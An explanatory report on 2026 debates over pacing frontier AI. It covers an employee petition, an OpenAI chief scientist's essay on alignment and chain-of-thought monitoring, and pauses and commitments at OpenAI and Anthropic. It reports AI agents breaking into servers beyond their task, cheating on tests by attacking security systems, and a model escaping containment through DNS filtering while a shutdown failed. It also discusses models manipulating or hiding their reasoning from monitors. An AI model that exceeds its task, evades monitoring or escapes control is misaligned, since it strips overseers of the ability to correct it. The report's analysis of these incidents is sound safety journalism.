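Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, could not have committed his company by signing. OpenAI committed itself in its own statement, which was more guarded than the essay Pachocki published in September. The notice matters most for Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, who signed and commented. Meta declined to comment, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly attacked rival labs' talk of "doom", so readers could not tell from Zhao's comments what Meta would do.

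Sam Altman's name was not on the launch list or in later accounts of the prominent signers, but he supported the idea in other ways. On the day of the launch, he said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace development so that society could "harden around" the new capabilities. The next day he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios. He has not explained why his name was absent. He may have thought a signature unnecessary once the company had made its own statement, or he may have preferred to keep some distance from a text that his staff had signed.

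Most OpenAI and Anthropic employees risked little by signing, because their employer agreed with the text. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how strongly any one of them felt. Jacob Coxon, who was on the launch list, left Anthropic within two months with a much harsher message.

### Did the text understate the danger?

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research group that regards advanced AI as likely to cause human extinction, went through the petition clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024." He objected most to the opening. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by saying it could dramatically improve commutes.

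Soares also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous, since a politician could take it to mean hacking incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while a signer could mean machines that replace humanity. He thought the references to security measures and oversight made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and he doubted either would hold back a superintelligent system. He proposed asking for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." But he praised the statement's frankness about automated research and was glad it existed.

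Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, including the complaint about the first sentence, and preferred Soares's version of the central clause. But he defended the petition because he thought its wording was about as strong as it could be while keeping the support of so many senior people and two companies. The word "stop" in particular, he thought, would have lost many of them. He accepted that the phrase about emerging risks was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

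The comments give Mowshowitz some support, though nobody can test how bolder wording would have fared. McCoy might well have refused to sign a text with "stop" in it, and Ball would have had to endorse more than he said he knew. However, a sentence broad enough to suit both Carroll, who can imagine an indefinite ban, and McCoy, who rejects one, gives a legislator little idea of what AI researchers would support.

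### Objections to any slowdown

Critics from the other side objected to the aim itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had partly anticipated this objection, writing that no country wants to slow down alone and asking for an international effort for that reason. But the objection also applies to an international effort, because nobody has shown that China would join or that the US could verify its compliance.

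Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, doubted the signers' good faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. This objection applies more to Amodei than to the hundreds of signers who don't run a company. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic stopped, rivals would carry on and it would lose its influence over them. But a company can still take some steps alone despite competition, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November.

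Other critics suspected that the leading labs wanted rules to protect their position. Huxiu quoted a Hacker News commenter who noted that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just topped the rankings, and asked whether the labs wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. That motive fits the timing, but the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier could also explain the timing, and The Next Web called the accusation "a charge, not a proven motive." A think-tank scholar accepted that companies might slow themselves down but found it intolerable for them to ask the government to impose global constraints on the whole industry.

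There are also financial reasons for the resistance. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so even a credible plan for a later slowdown could cost investors a great deal.

A reader of Mowshowitz's article questioned whether such letters work. The reader argued that employee letters succeed when they put pressure on management, citing the 2023 OpenAI staff letter, but that this one was addressed to a government with little wish to share control of a military technology with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that credible public signals make it politically easier for them to act.

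### The US government's response

According to The Next Web, the Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would put the US at a disadvantage to China, so the signers were asking it to reverse its position. Altman's talks at the White House show that officials had at least heard the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closer to the administration's earlier position when he said the US can't pause because China won't, although the signers had not asked for an American pause.

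Individual members of Congress were more receptive. Ted Lieu linked the petition to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, announced his support on August 4. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road," which the signers had not requested. Statements like these helped keep the subject under discussion but provided no money, and by early December 2026 the federal government had not announced a programme to build the tools the signers described.

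In September, the lawmakers who sponsored the three state AI safety laws wrote directly to the labs. They argued in the letter, which the New York State Assembly published, that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the companies to keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The employees had asked the federal government for help because their companies could not slow down alone, but the state lawmakers told the companies to start without waiting for it.

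## Jakub Pachocki's September 2026 essay and OpenAI's conduct

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* on the company's website. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, three days earlier. On the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its AI agents were working more than three days for every day its researchers worked. Pachocki runs the research he described, so readers could take the essay as either a plan for OpenAI or a warning about it.

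### The argument of *An Alien Mind*

Pachocki writes that developers make a model by repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and that the result is "grown more than designed." Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how it works. Large training runs are therefore experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people running them. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

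Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do the task someone sets it. Value alignment is whether it keeps to principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He is more worried about value alignment, because no training can cover every situation a model will encounter, and smarter models will encounter stranger situations.

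Labs have two main ways to teach values, and Pachocki thinks both can fail. In one, an AI judge scores the model's actions against written rules during reinforcement learning and rewards good behaviour. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, yet attacked servers clearly outside their task. The other method steers the model towards the better behaviour found in the human writing it learned from. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to justify whatever achieves the goal.

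Nobody has a good theory of how a model will carry its values into new situations, so labs have to watch what it does. OpenAI has mainly bet on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words as it works. If a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests and writes that it could edit the tests instead, a monitor can flag this. But if trainers penalized the model for such thoughts, it might learn to cheat without writing them down. OpenAI therefore tries to base rewards on results and not on the reasoning. It hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of training pressure.

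Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without written reasoning. He is hopeful that research can restore some of the lost reliability, for example by training monitors to read a network's internal activity. Even so, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

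Pachocki thinks defence is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He thinks other people's AI agents will attack computer systems and may help to engineer pathogens, so the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect itself. He adds that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness." Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called the argument circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. How much defence the world needs depends on what other developers build, so the argument for speed weakens if they all slow down together. Pachocki doesn't make that point directly, though it fits his support for coordination.

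Pachocki wants both to direct automated research at alignment and monitoring, with people still involved, and to coordinate a slowdown when those safeguards need time to catch up. He does not define "maximum speed" or name a result that should make a lab stop. The phrase "for much longer" also allows the present speed to continue for a while. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* therefore overstated his position by saying that nobody should be going this fast.

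### "I believe" and "OpenAI will"

Pachocki switches between speaking for OpenAI and for himself, once within a single sentence. He wrote that OpenAI will keep looking for technical solutions and "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed; however, I believe broader interventions are required." The promise to withhold scaling is the firmest in the essay, but "as needed" leaves OpenAI to decide when to act on it. The call for broader interventions is his own opinion about what the rest of the world should do.

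Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki writes on the company's behalf that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, because the company believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. In the next paragraph, speaking for himself, he says he doesn't necessarily think greatly accelerating research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. As head of research, he is therefore carrying out a strategy that he has doubts about for the field as a whole.

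Pachocki's sentence about maximum speed begins "Currently I believe", and the hope for voluntary slowdowns is also his own. Quoting these lines as an admission by OpenAI attributes its chief scientist's opinion to the company. Elsewhere, "we" seems to mean everyone working on AI, as when he writes that "we need to evolve" safety frameworks into mandatory rules. He doesn't say whether OpenAI will lobby for those rules.

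### Comparison with OpenAI's policies

Three months earlier, Pachocki had put his name to a much more cheerful company memo, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). *Built for broad benefit* compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and set OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organisation that could help the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed." OpenAI's leaders had therefore endorsed the idea of a coordinated slowdown before the Hugging Face break-in and the July petition, which Pachocki signed. In September he wrote only about the first goal, which he called by far the most urgent.

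Most of his main points have a counterpart in OpenAI's published positions or its lobbying.

| Subject | Pachocki's essay | OpenAI's position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone | OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed | It will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard | Repeats policy |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI directs its research towards it | It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 | Repeats policy |
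| Slowing down together | Voluntary slowdowns should become common until shared safety bars exist | An international body should be able to coordinate a slowdown | Goes further |
| Current speed | No lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer | OpenAI does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely | Goes further |
| Safety frameworks | Outsiders should enforce mandatory versions | OpenAI judges its own compliance and, according to Alex Bores, has fought audit mandates | Conflicts |
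| Public reports on self-improvement | No specific proposal | The law should require them from OpenAI and other companies | OpenAI goes further |

The conflict over audits is the most serious, because an outside auditor could overrule OpenAI's judgement about when to slow down. Axios reported that the lobbying Bores criticised included efforts in Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the industry, and a company can support audits in principle while opposing a particular bill, perhaps because it would prefer one national rule. But OpenAI's reply, as reported by Axios, was about other safeguards, including a planned policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that the company did not yet have one.

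OpenAI also decides how to apply its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought the models behind the Hugging Face break-in met this standard on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about it. The first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level was Astra, which had no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by then, so Pachocki was proposing to make such frameworks mandatory while OpenAI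 was still changing its own.

Altman's public remarks moved toward the essay's position. In August he wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reported. In the week before the essay he was still telling Bloomberg TV that the industry had not done enough to communicate AI's benefits, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). He then reposted the essay, calling it important. Within days he told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

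On September 12, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). He also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in US companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). However, Altman talked to staff about slowing down with rivals, which asked less of OpenAI than Pachocki's promise that the company would hold back alone if necessary.

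### Astra's release and the companion post

Two days before launching Astra, OpenAI made its case for releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

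Pachocki described Astra as significantly better aligned than Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, was not convinced and wanted OpenAI to make such claims more precise. The result of the cheating test is precise, but Pachocki's own argument is a reason not to read too much into it, because OpenAI modelled the test on a known failure and he worries most about how models behave in situations nobody has foreseen.

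Releasing Astra doesn't directly contradict the essay, which is about training ever more powerful models, because Astra was already finished. OpenAI's restart of a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, nine days before the essay, is harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI had held back this kind of run, intended for future versions of Astra, while it raised its safety and security requirements. The company could fairly say that it had slowed down until it was ready, but it had set those requirements itself. Two days after the essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

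OpenAI published a companion post, *Research acceleration* (2026), on the same day as the essay, without a named author. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than the time its people worked. The company announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

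The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. One agent running day and night counts as three eight-hour workdays, so the average is roughly one agent always running for each researcher at work. Kahn therefore overstated it by calling it three days of "research output." OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of agent use. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

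The median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth spent more than $7,000. OpenAI published these numbers to inform public debate about self-improving AI. It later repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a business post explaining how more capable models lead customers to spend more.

### Where the computing power went

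OpenAI restricted its research twice during the summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with tighter controls. In response to the break-in, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Forkast attributed this pause to the finding that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk under the framework, but in OpenAI's chronology the pause came before that finding.

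OpenAI applied the framework on August 7, when early evidence about Astra led it to confine the model to more secure research environments. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the Trump administration of its plan to delay the release.

The July shutdown sharply reduced the computing power going to reinforcement learning, while the August restriction mostly shifted it from Astra-class models to other models. In the week after the restriction, the number of GPUs (the chips used for training) that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

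OpenAI did not give the change in the total, but these three figures are enough to calculate it. The 17.2% increase for other work equalled 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models lost in their 59.2% cut, so other work had about 2.9 times Astra's allocation before August 7. Out of every 100 units of computing power at that point, Astra-class models had about 25.5 and other work had 74.5. Astra-class models then lost 15.1 units and other work gained 12.8, so the total fell to 97.7, a drop of about 2.3%.

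This agrees with OpenAI's description of the total as "largely unchanged." The 85% is approximate, but any offset from 80 to 90% would mean the total fell by only 1.4 to 3.2%. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, so they can't show what happened to its research as a whole.

OpenAI intended the August restriction to keep a potentially dangerous model in safer surroundings, not to cut its total computing power. Researchers found other uses for the chips, which shows how little restricting one model may slow a lab down. OpenAI concluded that discussions of pacing should also cover what happens to computing power that new controls free up. The Next Web pointed out that the chips were reused inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. An agreement between labs that covered only certain models would have the same weakness, because each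 lab could shift its chips to models outside the agreement.

OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### The September pause and later releases

On September 20, two weeks after the essay, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours later.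 OpenAI had said in August that, for its most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI responded in late September with a broader pause. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had checked its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It also abandoned further training of the model that had escaped and planned a new training run with better alignment. In early October, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems and stopped training its most advanced models. This was probably the same pause, since the details match.

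OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed frontier training, about four weeks after the suspension. It had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company moved the work into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The attacking agents found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. In mid-November, OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

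The autumn pause is the best evidence that OpenAI meant its promise to withhold scaling. OpenAI acted alone, stopped for about twice as long as in July and abandoned a model in training. But it began both pauses only after models had escaped, and the changes it described when it resumed were mainly about containment. Keeping a model offline limits the harm it can do, but is little evidence that its values have improved. Pachocki had asked for confidence in alignment and monitoring, and for safety bars that other labs would share.

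### Policy, personal warning or positioning

Pachocki's essay appeared under his name and job title in the safety and research categories of OpenAI's site, without the usual notice that he was speaking only for himself. OpenAI has not explained who approved the text. The company must at least have been willing to publish it, though that does not mean it agreed with every sentence. Altman's repost mattered because he can commit OpenAI, but he praised the essay as a whole without adopting any particular proposal.

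There is a good case that the essay signaled company policy. Pachocki had already spoken for OpenAI on the subject at a press briefing on August 18, where he described "an incredible feeling of urgency." Altman discussed a slowdown with staff less than a week after the essay, and OpenAI paused training again before the end of the month. But the essay was too vague for rivals to tell what would make OpenAI stop, or for how long.

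The passages on monitoring are the best evidence that Pachocki's warning was sincere. A company concerned mainly with its image would be unlikely to announce, three days after a major release, that its main method of checking models was becoming less effective. An OpenAI employee who posts as vie wrote that this attitude had always been common inside the company but that its public communications had not shown it enough. In August, a source had told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

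Pachocki may also have had a more immediate reason to write about monitoring. Mowshowitz described him as rushing to correct misunderstandings after a leak about changes to Astra's architecture briefly made the model seem even harder to monitor than it was. Outsiders may therefore have already been discussing some of the problems he was frank about.

A more suspicious interpretation is that OpenAI wants regulation that suits it. It already has a safety framework and an expensive monitoring system, so mandatory standards could be a heavier burden for smaller rivals. New rivals were appearing, including Recursive Superintelligence, a lab working on self-improving AI, which had raised $650 million, according to Insurance Journal. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* had suggested that the June memo might mainly be meant to make OpenAI look magnanimous before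 it sold shares to the public. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra.

The lobbying Bores described doesn't fit this interpretation very well. If OpenAI wanted mandatory audits to burden its competitors, it would have little reason to fight such audits in Massachusetts. It may want to appear to favour regulation while keeping control over the details, but the evidence for that motive is circumstantial.

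Pachocki probably believed what he wrote, and OpenAI acted on the part of his essay that left the decision to the company. There is no sign that speaking out harmed him, since Altman, his chief executive, praised the essay. OpenAI's support for pacing has brought some legal risk. TechSpot reported that Altman's backing for Amodei's call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Mowshowitz thought the essay was probably the best account of the situation from inside a major lab, but that OpenAI still had to act on it. He suggested turning OpenAI's promises to slow or stop into hard commitments under SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI would then face legal consequences for breaking them and could no longer decide alone what "as needed" meant.

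## Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's commitments on pausing

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise that could have forced it to stop training. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had defended the withdrawal, although he had also warned publicly about AI that trains its own successors. Both men are co-founders, and their public statements mostly match the company's. It is harder to establish how much of what they say Anthropic has bound itself to do.

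### Kaplan's role in the safety policy

Kaplan is a physicist who helped discover scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. In October 2024, he succeeded another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a formal role under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework.

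Under the policy at the time, the officer proposed changes to the board, approved decisions to train or deploy models, and checked major contracts against the policy. Staff who thought the company was breaking its rules could report this to the officer. The officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough.

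When the person in that post makes a statement about risk, they are therefore speaking partly for the company. Jakub Pachocki can advise OpenAI to hold a model back, but the officer at Anthropic could have held one back by refusing to approve it. Kaplan's remarks to journalists were not formal decisions, though, and bound nobody. The arrangement also has an obvious weakness, because a founder who helps lead the research and owns part of the company judges whether the results are safe.

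### The promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic released the first version of the policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what its rivals did.

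The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they believed a rival was ahead, Anthropic could continue under this test, however high they judged the risk.

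Kaplan explained the change to Time magazine that month. He said that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping its training, and that commitments to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. He denied that the company was making a U-turn. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that its example would lead to similar rules for everyone, but this had largely not happened.

The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise without a condition about them. By 2026 its models were much closer to the point where it might have had to keep that promise. Outsiders had reason to wonder how long the replacement would last, and Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July.

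### Kaplan on AI that trains its successors

In December 2025, two months before the revision, Kaplan told the Guardian that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train more powerful ones by themselves. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests up to roughly human ability, but much less sure beyond that, because nobody would know where the process would end once AI was improving itself.

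Kaplan described a decision for humanity that was still some years away. By June 2026, when Anthropic published its own account of recursive self-improvement, Claude was already writing most of the company's code. That account described the same danger Kaplan had, but it made his timetable look slow. Companies were making the decision gradually by handing over more of the work to AI, and there was no single date on which anyone would be asked to agree.

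### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

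He also wrote that he was worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay's plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

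Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The evaluators were to check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) treated this commitment as the essay's main news. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

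Anthropic kept this promise quickly. By the end of November, it had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, along with SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### The steps announced in November

Amodei's second essay contained three separate restrictions, which press reports sometimes confused. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pretrain, but CyberScoop described them as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

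Anthropic moved the start of that pretraining from November to January to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

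The second restriction concerns finished models. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported this as the main news in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The release pause has a more direct commercial cost than the training delay because some launches were delayed. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

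The third is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

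Anthropic also moved staff. In recent months, dozens of technical employees had left its model-building teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following them. This may matter more than the six weeks, because it keeps experienced people away from capabilities research beyond January.

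Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay slows Anthropic down. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The embedded evaluators are a better safeguard against a sham pause if they can see the training schedule and are free to publish what they find.

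Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay, but Nolan reported that rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown or mistaken.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026) published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* the day after the essay appeared.

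The estimate comes from the group's mathematical model of AI progress, in which AI systems speed up research by doing more and more of it. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a wide range of outcomes, and the median is the middle one. The delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can go on testing new methods and improving existing models during the six weeks, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

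The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it slows the research itself and applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

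The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

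A limit on computing power could cause a much longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that independent auditors verify how labs divide their computing power, and that labs shift most of it from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

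| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
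| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even if all the estimates are off by a factor of two or three, Anthropic's voluntary steps fall far short of the year or two of delay that Amodei had said would make a real difference. He presented them as first steps, and the larger delay would have to come from legislation.

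### What Amodei wants from Congress

Amodei had already complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In November he proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to slow the whole frontier.

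For the last of these, he considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. CyberScoop reported that he was open to both but preferred the second, because it would reward companies for making their models safer. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power. Its forecasters doubt that anyone can yet assess a model's risks well enough to avoid disputed judgement calls, whereas an auditor can check how much computing power a lab used.

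Amodei also thought that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company might be expected to want the opposite in return for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions. These positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants a weak national law for its own protection, though its lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence.

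### The share-sale filing and METR's assessment

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the first amendment to its share-sale filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the second, on November 10, it said it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a safety document dated one day earlier. Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

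Zinner thought both documents could be true, since one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading. The threshold applies to a speed-up that Anthropic observes or expects, so the company can meet it before any one model does.

METR's assessment, published on November 5, is the best outside evidence. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

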